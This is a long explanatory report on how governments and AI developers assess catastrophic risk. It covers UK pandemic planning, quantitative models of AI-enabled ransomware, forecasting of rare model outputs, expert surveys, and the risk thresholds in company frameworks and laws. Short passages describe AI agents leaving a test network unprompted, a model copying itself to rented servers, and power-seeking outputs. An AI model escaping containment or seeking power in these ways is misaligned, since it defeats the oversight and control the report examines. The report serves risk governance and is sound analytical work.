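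The strategy was supposed to be flexible enough for pandemics other than influenza, but the government virtually abandoned it as soon as COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

### Ranking, scenario or capability

The register's ranking was roughly right. Pandemic influenza was at the top, and Hallett accepts that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. Ranking new diseases higher would have made little difference as long as their scenario included only 200 deaths.

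The scenario was certainly too narrow, but not for the reason Mengesha and colleagues give. They attribute the failure to influenza preparations that did not anticipate people spreading the disease without symptoms. But Hallett's table of past pandemics lists infection without symptoms as widespread in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and not in SARS. Planners who had thought hard about influenza would already have had to allow for infected people who did not feel ill.

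The neglected capability looks like the more serious fault. If the worst-case influenza had arrived in 2020, the UK would have had no better means of slowing it than it had for Covid-19. Adding a coronavirus scenario that also assumed large numbers of people would inevitably fall ill would probably have produced a second plan for coping with deaths. Former health secretaries Hancock and Jeremy Hunt told the Inquiry that this assumption was a basic failure. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but also needed a plan for when everything else failed.

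Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised the problem in 2013, when he wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly effectively to plan for handling emergencies and cleaning up afterwards, but inconsistently to decide on prevention. He repeated this to officials twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

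Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, defended the approach by arguing that nobody can plan for everything, so the government should use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities it needs and then adapt them quickly to whatever happens. Her unit did not have the staff to plan for many pandemic scenarios. Her argument is essentially the one for hazard-agnostic backstops, and it is a good one, but it depends on having built the right capabilities. The UK could adapt its hospital and mortuary arrangements to a coronavirus, but it had no mass testing system to adapt.

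Plans can also be too general. By 2019 the Welsh Government's corporate risk register used the term "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency and did not specifically consider a pandemic. Nobody could use such an entry to decide what to buy or whom to train. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior civil servant, admitted to the Inquiry that the risks were "too generalised" and had probably given false reassurance.

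Hallett recommends planning for a range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had advised in 2021. She also wants officials to start from a risk, build the capabilities to deal with it, and then recalculate the risk using the capabilities they actually have. If a country can test, trace and isolate on a large scale, a pandemic will probably kill fewer people, so the pandemic's position on the grid should change.

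Risk assessments should also cover the government's own countermeasures. UK output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and in 2022 a government board noted that the risk assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures. Officials cannot examine the side effects of a response beforehand if they have to invent it during an emergency.

The Inquiry had access to thousands of documents and could compel witnesses to testify, so its findings are strong evidence about what the UK had and had not prepared. They are weaker evidence about how much difference better preparation would have made, because one country's history has no comparison group. Hallett says only that some of the human and financial cost might have been avoided.

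### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Comparing countries can show whether general preparedness reduces harm. In October 2019, two months before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. Working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, they scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health systems, international commitments and "risk environment", which includes political stability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. Both later had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them.

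Early in the pandemic, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by how well they had performed. Their ranking did not match the index, which had overrated the United States in particular. Aitken, Chin and colleagues (2020) reported that the index did predict the burden of Covid-19, "but in the opposite direction", meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have a heavier burden.

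Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the index with countries' deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 and with how quickly they detected their first case. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31). In a regression that included other characteristics of each country, one extra point on the index went with about 1% more deaths, which was indistinguishable from no effect. One extra percentage point in the share of the population aged 65 or over went with about 10% more deaths, so a country with a share ten points higher would have about 2.6 times as many. The index also did little to predict how quickly a country found its first case, which depended mainly on how likely travellers were to bring the virus from China.

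Differences in age and record-keeping can make a well-prepared country look worse than a less prepared one. Suppose a well-prepared country with an old population loses 1,000 people per million and records nearly all of those deaths. A less prepared country with a young population loses 600 per million but records only one death in six, so its official figure is 100. The prepared country's official death rate is ten times the other's, but counting every death reduces the ratio to 1.7. Suppose also that, if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country, the older population would have lost 2,000 per million and the younger one 300. The prepared country then had half the deaths expected for its age structure, and the other had twice the number expected for its own.

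Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made this adjustment in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They took estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number a country would normally have had, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They divided these by the deaths expected from each country's age structure, then compared the ratios with the index, controlling for national income. This time a higher score was associated with lower mortality, with a regression coefficient of −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.07). Of the index's categories, risk environment had the strongest association, at −0.30.

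This result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce it with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which they say rely more on officially reported Covid-19 deaths. Where a country has no good death records, IHME estimates its excess deaths from other information, including the quality of its health care, and this could create part of the correlation. Some members of Ledesma's team had also helped to produce the index.

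Another large study that adjusted for age and under-reporting, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), did not find the same benefit. It covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful relation between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust had a stronger relation with infections. If that relation were causal and people everywhere trusted each other at least as much as people in Denmark do, the world might have had about 40% fewer infections.

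The early studies are poor evidence that preparedness is useless, since age and missing records could by themselves have given the correlation the wrong sign. The later studies are mixed and give at most weak support to the view that preparedness helps. Even a firm correlation would not show that preparedness was the cause, because countries with high scores also tend to have effective governments and reliable institutions, which save lives in many ways unrelated to pandemic plans. An emergency agency also cannot create a stable political system.

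The index is also limited as evidence about backstops because it mainly recorded whether a country had certain capacities on paper, not whether its leaders would use them. It also combined many capacities into one score, so a country could rank second in the world without a testing system it could expand. The studies cover many countries but only one virus, so they cannot show whether a country that handled Covid-19 well would also handle a cyber attack well.

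### Fifteen scenarios and the list they produced

A government that wants to prepare for all hazards still has to imagine some specific ones to decide what to build. In the mid-2000s the US Department of Homeland Security did this with 15 National Planning Scenarios. Its planners identified about 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require, selected some 300 as critical, and grouped those into capabilities such as mass care and emergency communications. The 2007 edition of the Target Capabilities List contained 37 of these capabilities.

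According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. That count is correct if it includes every deliberate attack, among them a nuclear bomb, anthrax, contaminated food, a cyber attack and four different uses of chemicals. The other three scenarios were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. A planner who ranked capabilities by the number of scenarios that needed them would have put treating chemical casualties well ahead of coastal evacuation, although hurricanes reach the United States in most years. Analysts introduce this kind of hidden weighting whenever they count scenarios instead of assigning them probabilities.

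The scenarios may have had only a modest effect on the list itself. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a draft with 36 capabilities and found that 30 of them applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as to terrorist attacks. But nearly three-quarters of that year's Homeland Security grants for first responders went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. The scenarios were not the only reason, since Congress and the president had also told the department to emphasise terrorism. Still, a mostly general list does not guarantee general preparedness if the budget goes to one kind of threat.

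The scenarios also became outdated, and Mengesha and colleagues complain that a fixed set from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. They propose that planners declare in advance which dimensions the scenarios must vary along, and revise the set when agreed warning signs appear. Declaring the dimensions makes bias in the scenarios easier to challenge, though planners still have to choose which dimensions to use.

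### The UK's capability test and its treatment of AI

The UK now supplements its ranking of risks with a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to its own worst-case scenarios. The 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, the Cabinet Office set up a dedicated "red team" to challenge the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. Hallett had recommended using such teams regularly because advisers before the pandemic had been prone to groupthink. The government says it is acting on "systemic findings" from the exercise but does not say what they were or how each capability performed, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

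Local bodies have had a similar assessment since 2024, covering evacuation, fuel shortages, cyber attacks, excess deaths and other emergencies. The government also held its largest pandemic exercise, PEGASUS, and now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread, instead of basing its main scenario on influenza. These changes improve on the arrangements of 2019, but mostly in preparing for another pandemic.

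The Cabinet Office's report lists AI under "longer term challenges", alongside geopolitical tension and fragile supply chains, and mentions concerns about jobs, trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes. The refreshed risk register includes several emergencies that an AI system could cause, such as a failure of digital systems, disruption to data infrastructure and cyber attacks on essential services. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, officials could use the plans for the loss of that network, whatever the cause. But if a model copied itself to rented servers and had not yet damaged anything, none of these entries would obviously apply.

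Mengesha and colleagues argue that because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, the UK can currently prepare for a sudden AI emergency only through the National Capabilities Assessment. The assessment now measures readiness only against scenarios in the government's planning assumptions, so the UK could do well on all 23 capabilities and still lack one that no scenario requires, such as the ability to find and shut down copies of a model on commercial servers. Adding a few varied AI scenarios would take few resources.

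It would also force a decision about who is in charge. Hallett wanted the government to abolish the system of lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country, and she cites an official warning that the system can stall in novel crises that do not belong to any one department. The government has kept it but strengthened the Cabinet Office's role. In a 2025 update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK Government calls its general framework for crises "risk agnostic" and says that a separate plan for each catastrophic risk sets out what the Cabinet Office and the lead department will do. An AI emergency that is not on the list would have the general framework but no such plan, and officials might have to decide who was responsible during the emergency. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the assessment's method, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and expects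 to apply the results from 2027.

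## Attempts to estimate the probability of severe AI harm

British officials could estimate the annual probability of pandemic influenza at 3% by counting three pandemics in a century. Severe AI incidents are too few and too new for this method, so researchers have instead modelled attacks step by step, extrapolated from outputs that a model rarely produces, and questioned hundreds of experts. A developer can use a numerical risk threshold to decide whether to release a model only if one of these methods gives an estimate precise enough to compare with the threshold.

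### Why set a limit at all

Koessler and colleagues think limits are worth setting even while the estimates are poor, partly for consistency. A developer that chooses its capability thresholds for hacking and biology by judgement alone might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in one area and 1 in 100,000 in the other, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues concede that the developer could spot this mismatch from estimates in common units, even without a limit. But a limit also commits the company to a response it agreed to beforehand if it exceeds the limit. The company remains free to choose its safeguards, which is useful when the best ones may change within a year.

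A limit for AI can also be compared with limits in other industries. Regulators have mostly copied each other's figures, and many limit any given individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator copying an existing limit could therefore justify figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

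The alternative is to work out the trade-offs directly by deciding how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, how much safety may cost, and whether it is worse to block a safe system or to release a dangerous one. Maritime regulators applied aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths to ships, using company revenue to measure the benefits. This would work badly for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. But companies already make these trade-offs implicitly whenever they release a model. Koessler and colleagues want them made openly, and ultimately by regulators, who have more legitimacy.

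The regulator must also decide which harms count towards the limit. For rocket launches, the US once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three. If a regulator instead allowed 1 in 10,000 a year for each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the total could reach about 1 in 420 a year.

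For harms that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. This requires a baseline, and some baselines can make the limit ineffective. If a company may include its competitors' models in the baseline, every company can cite the others' models to excuse a reckless release.

### Using the limit to set a capability threshold

The main objection to numerical risk thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues share, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. This is partly because the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One partial remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that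 no one assessor controls the total risk estimate.

Koessler and colleagues would therefore not make a company automatically cancel a release that exceeded a risk threshold. The company might instead have to notify its board or regulator, or run more tests. They would mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 1,000 per year to the chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts believe that ten groups attempt an attack each year, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. Experts then judge that a model able to troubleshoot laboratory work would raise each group's chance by 5 in 10,000. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it needs safeguards that stop at least 80% of the groups from getting such help.

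If there are actually 50 groups, the safeguards have to stop 96% of them. The developer's tests would not show this, because they measure what the model can do, not how many people want to misuse it. The uncertainty in the risk estimate remains, but it now affects where the capability threshold is set and how strong the safeguards must be.

### A ransomware model, step by step

The most detailed public attempt to calculate an AI risk concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, using a method from a companion paper by a SaferAI-led team, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of a successful attempt.

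One scenario involves ransomware gangs of about ten people. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI:

- **Gangs.** They assumed about 700 ransomware groups worldwide, of which roughly 200 were the right size. Of those, 40% attacked companies of this size, 40% both stole and encrypted data, and 29% got in through a software flaw. This left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.
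- **Attempts.** A gang's working hours suggested 150 attacks a year, figures on past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the members motivated suggested 400. They chose 200.
- **Success.** They listed the necessary steps, such as getting in, gaining an administrator's privileges and encrypting the files, and estimated the chance of each one given that the previous step had succeeded. Multiplying these gave 6.4%.
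- **Cost.** Recovery costs about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransoms add about $165,000 per attack.

The result is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues needed to know how each factor would change if the gangs had a capable model. They used tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as a scale of ability. Experts estimated each factor assuming the gangs' AI could complete a given task, and gave a lowest, highest and best value along with their confidence in the range. They then discussed and revised their answers. This was slow, with 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, and only nine of the 43 experts invited took part. For the full set of nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates by playing five imaginary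 security specialists.

A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times across the experts. With the simulated experts and the best AI of October 2025, the most likely loss from the ransomware scenario was about $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, roughly 200 times as much. The earlier figure of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a higher average, so their similarity does not mean that AI made no difference. If AI could complete every benchmark task, that range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion.

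Even this range probably understates the disagreement. The human experts expected AI to increase the losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely, possibly because one language model played all five. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI reduced the risk. They reasoned that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from their ranges being narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average.

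Ransomware is also a favourable case for this kind of modelling. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year by these gangs alone, and analysts can draw on surveys, police reports and records of ransom payments. Murray and colleagues checked their ransom figures by scaling them up to all gangs. This gave $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published global total of $813 million. A first-of-its-kind AI disaster would have no such records, so there is little reason to expect a narrower range for it.

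They also chose scenarios partly for their historical prevalence, and all nine begin with a human attacker. None would have covered the opening case, in which agents left their test network without anyone telling them to. Adding up the nine models would therefore estimate only part of the cyber risk from AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to produce a more complete list of hazards. Assessors start from the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, specialist knowledge and tools, and look for hazards connected with each one. They then trace how these aspects could lead to harm to society, working both forward from the aspects and backward from the harms. For each risk, they record their evidence and assumptions and choose a likelihood band and a severity band. A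 workbook combines the results into a report card.

The bands are typically a factor of ten wide, because Wisakanto and colleagues don't think the evidence supports precise probabilities. The range widens when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and assessors put the probability of each between 1% and 10%. The probability of all three is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. If there is one attempt a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year falls inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the risk is below the limit.

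Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why AI does not suit the traditional method. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the results, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers missed, and its behaviour can change with each update. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

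They recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimate for hazards that nobody has thought of. Examining each aspect of the system in turn should increase the share of hazards that the estimate covers, but the right size for the buffer is still a guess.

### Forecasting a model's rare outputs

A developer may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to users who ask billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict failures too rare to appear in the test.

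One method estimates, for each test question, the probability that the model will produce a specified bad output. This probability can be far too small to measure by sampling answers, but a developer can calculate the probability of a particular text directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. The method then focuses on the questions with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger.

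In an invented example of the extrapolation, e^(−s) is the highest probability of the bad output for any question in a sample, so a smaller s means a more dangerous question. Among 100 questions, s is 16, a chance of about 1 in 9 million. Among 10,000 questions, s is 8, or about 1 in 3,000. If s keeps halving whenever the number of questions grows a hundredfold, it will be 4 among a million questions, and the most dangerous one will produce the bad output about once in 55 attempts. The developer can predict this from the smaller samples without ever having seen the bad output.

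Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had used. The forecasts depend on the trend continuing. In the example, if the step from 10,000 questions to a million reduced s to 60% of its value instead of 50%, the worst of the million would produce the bad output about once in 120 attempts. This error would be small compared with those in the ransomware model.

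This precision is possible because the question is narrower. The developer has to specify the bad output before measuring its probability, so the method cannot forecast behaviour that nobody has thought of. The test questions must also resemble the ones users will ask, and that is doubtful when some users are searching for weaknesses. And the probability that a chatbot gives out a dangerous recipe is only one factor in the probability that someone uses the recipe to kill people.

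### What experts say

The broadest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

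The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity, first if organisations and governments add no AI-specific safeguards and then if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval of the average) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
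| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they are a poor measure of how far the experts disagreed. An average of about 21% could come from a panel where nearly everyone said 21%, or from one where 60% said 5% and 40% said 46%. The second panel's median would be only 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

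The percentages for different risks also cannot be added together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 85%, but these categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both of the first two. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the percentages into a single figure. Some of the 24 risks, such as inequality and environmental harm, would build up gradually rather than occur as incidents that an emergency team could respond to.

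Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for a catastrophe with 800 million deaths, while their definition required one million. The different definitions must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists know more about AI, but those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Nobody can yet check which group is better calibrated on catastrophes that have not happened.

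### Comparing the estimates with a limit

Suppose a government decided that the ransomware in the SaferAI scenario should cost no more than $500 million a year on average. The range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion includes that limit, so it doesn't show whether the limit would be met. The same is true of any other limit within the range. The government could confidently say that the risk was below $5 billion or above $1 million, but it could probably reach those conclusions without a model.

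A limit on the probability of a severe incident is harder still to apply, because the model estimates an average annual loss. The 5% chance of a figure above $1.75 billion reflects uncertainty about that average, not the chance that losses in a single year will exceed that amount. At $0.8 million per attack, the gangs would need about 1,250 successful attacks in a year to cause $1 billion of damage. Whether this could happen depends mainly on whether one software flaw could expose many companies at once, so analysts would need to model how attacks cluster.

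The experts' figures far exceed a probability limit such as the 1 in 10,000 per year in the opening case. A 21.5% risk over five years is about 4.7% per year, or 470 times that limit. Even 5% over five years, which all 24 risks reached or exceeded with pragmatic safeguards, is about 100 times the limit. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The tournament estimates, spread evenly over seven years, range from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year, which includes the limit. Whether AI meets the limit therefore depends heavily on which group's estimates the regulator accepts.

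A regulator could still use a wide estimate by requiring its upper end to be below the limit, much as the NRC's draft guide does for reactor accidents. In the ransomware model, the upper end was about 17 times the most likely value. With the same spread, a developer's most likely value would have to be at most about 1 in 170,000 per year to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Such a rule gives developers a reason to collect better evidence, but they could also pass by claiming more certainty than they have. Murray and colleagues found that some of their human experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, while others hardly did. A regulator would have to judge whether a narrow range came from good evidence or from overconfidence.

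### What rough estimates are still good for

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they published them because experts can argue more productively about specific numbers. For example, their count of ransomware gangs assumes that 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data, but they also cite reports that over 90% of ransomware attacks involve data theft. If 93% of the gangs used both methods, the count would rise from ten to about 22, and the estimated loss would more than double. A critic with better data can correct that one assumption and recalculate the total, which would be much harder if the report had simply called the risk "high".

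A rough model can also rank safeguards when the uncertain factors affect all of them equally. In the ransomware example, halving the attackers' chance of success cuts the total loss by 50%, halving the cost of recovery cuts it by 40%, and halving ransom payments cuts it by 10%. These percentages do not depend on the number of gangs.

Rankings are less reliable when they compare different kinds of risk, because the uncertain factors no longer cancel out. In the Delphi study, the average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which safeguards would work, so a government could not use the results alone to decide how to spend its money.

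Even where the ranking is stable, it covers only the modelled harm. In the ransomware scenario, faster patching would reduce the attackers' chance of success, while tested backups would reduce the cost of recovery. If each measure halves its factor, patching ranks slightly higher in the model. But the same backups would also help a company whose files were destroyed by a runaway agent or a failed update, a benefit the model doesn't include.

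## Thresholds in company policies and in law

AI companies and legislators have had to set thresholds before anyone could estimate the risks precisely. The most important documents are the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Three of them define severe harm in deaths or dollars of damage, but none of the six sets a maximum probability for such harm.

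### Severity figures without likelihood figures

California's law, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures for New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

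California's law gives no guide to likelihood beyond the words "foreseeable and material". It contains no figure for deciding whether a model's risk is material, whether its chance of contributing to such an incident is 1 in 50 per year or 1 in 50,000. Each developer sets thresholds in its own framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for failing to follow that framework, not for missing a standard shared with other companies. This light approach may explain why the law passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026, found that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

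The EU Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed it by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the central measure as a promise to set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk. Companies must define these thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers, by what a model can do. They may add estimates of risk, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also justify their criteria for accepting a risk, and must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A company could therefore adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, but the Code does not require one.

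The company frameworks don't quantify likelihood either. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm implies a likelihood, but readers can't calculate it because the threshold specifies no amount. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

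| Document | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No deaths or dollars; one threshold refers to events comparable to Covid-19 or worse | No figure |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | "Severe scale" | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | No figure | Companies may add risk estimates |
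| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
| New York RAISE Act | Same figures as California | No figure |

The severity figures are hard to defend. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that nobody had justified those numbers, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its model in a lower risk class. Anthropic has since dropped the figures and now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as an example. This gives the company more room to interpret the term.

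### If-then commitments

Most company thresholds are part of "if-then" commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then its developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying release or development if necessary. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. For example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help.

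Such a commitment is most useful when the safeguard takes a long time to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from skilled thieves. A developer can install a cheap, quick safeguard as soon as the risk looks plausible. Karnofsky would also leave out dangers that society is likely to control after the first incidents. If criminals began using AI for fraud, for instance, banks would probably improve their fraud detection before losses became enormous.

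For the remaining dangers, he looks for a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion. He quantifies the damage but not the likelihood. For damage of $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion if "nontrivial" means 1%, but only $10 million if it means 0.01%. A $100 million safeguard that removed the whole risk would look worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.01%.

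Developers also need a way to test whether a model has crossed a tripwire. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a disaster, but the developer would have no practical way to show this and should act as if the tripwire had been crossed. Easier tests are useful mainly when the model fails them, since it would then probably fail the harder ones too.

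Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The wording of a threshold can weaken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from Meta's framework under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a competitor's model could enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own had not reached the threshold.

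### OpenAI reaches its highest cyber level

OpenAI's framework has two levels for dangerous abilities. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

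OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

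The designation therefore led to safeguards and restricted access, as an if-then commitment should, but it did not prevent the release. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had announced that a threshold had been crossed, but they could not tell from the framework whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, because it does not define "sufficiently minimize" numerically. They also could not compare the decision with other companies' rules, since Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber level at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

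### Anthropic makes its promise to pause conditional

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with conditional promises, which remain in version 3.4.

Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. It must then delay until its own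 precautions are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but other sources of progress slowed enough to cancel the gain. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would trigger neither promise to delay.

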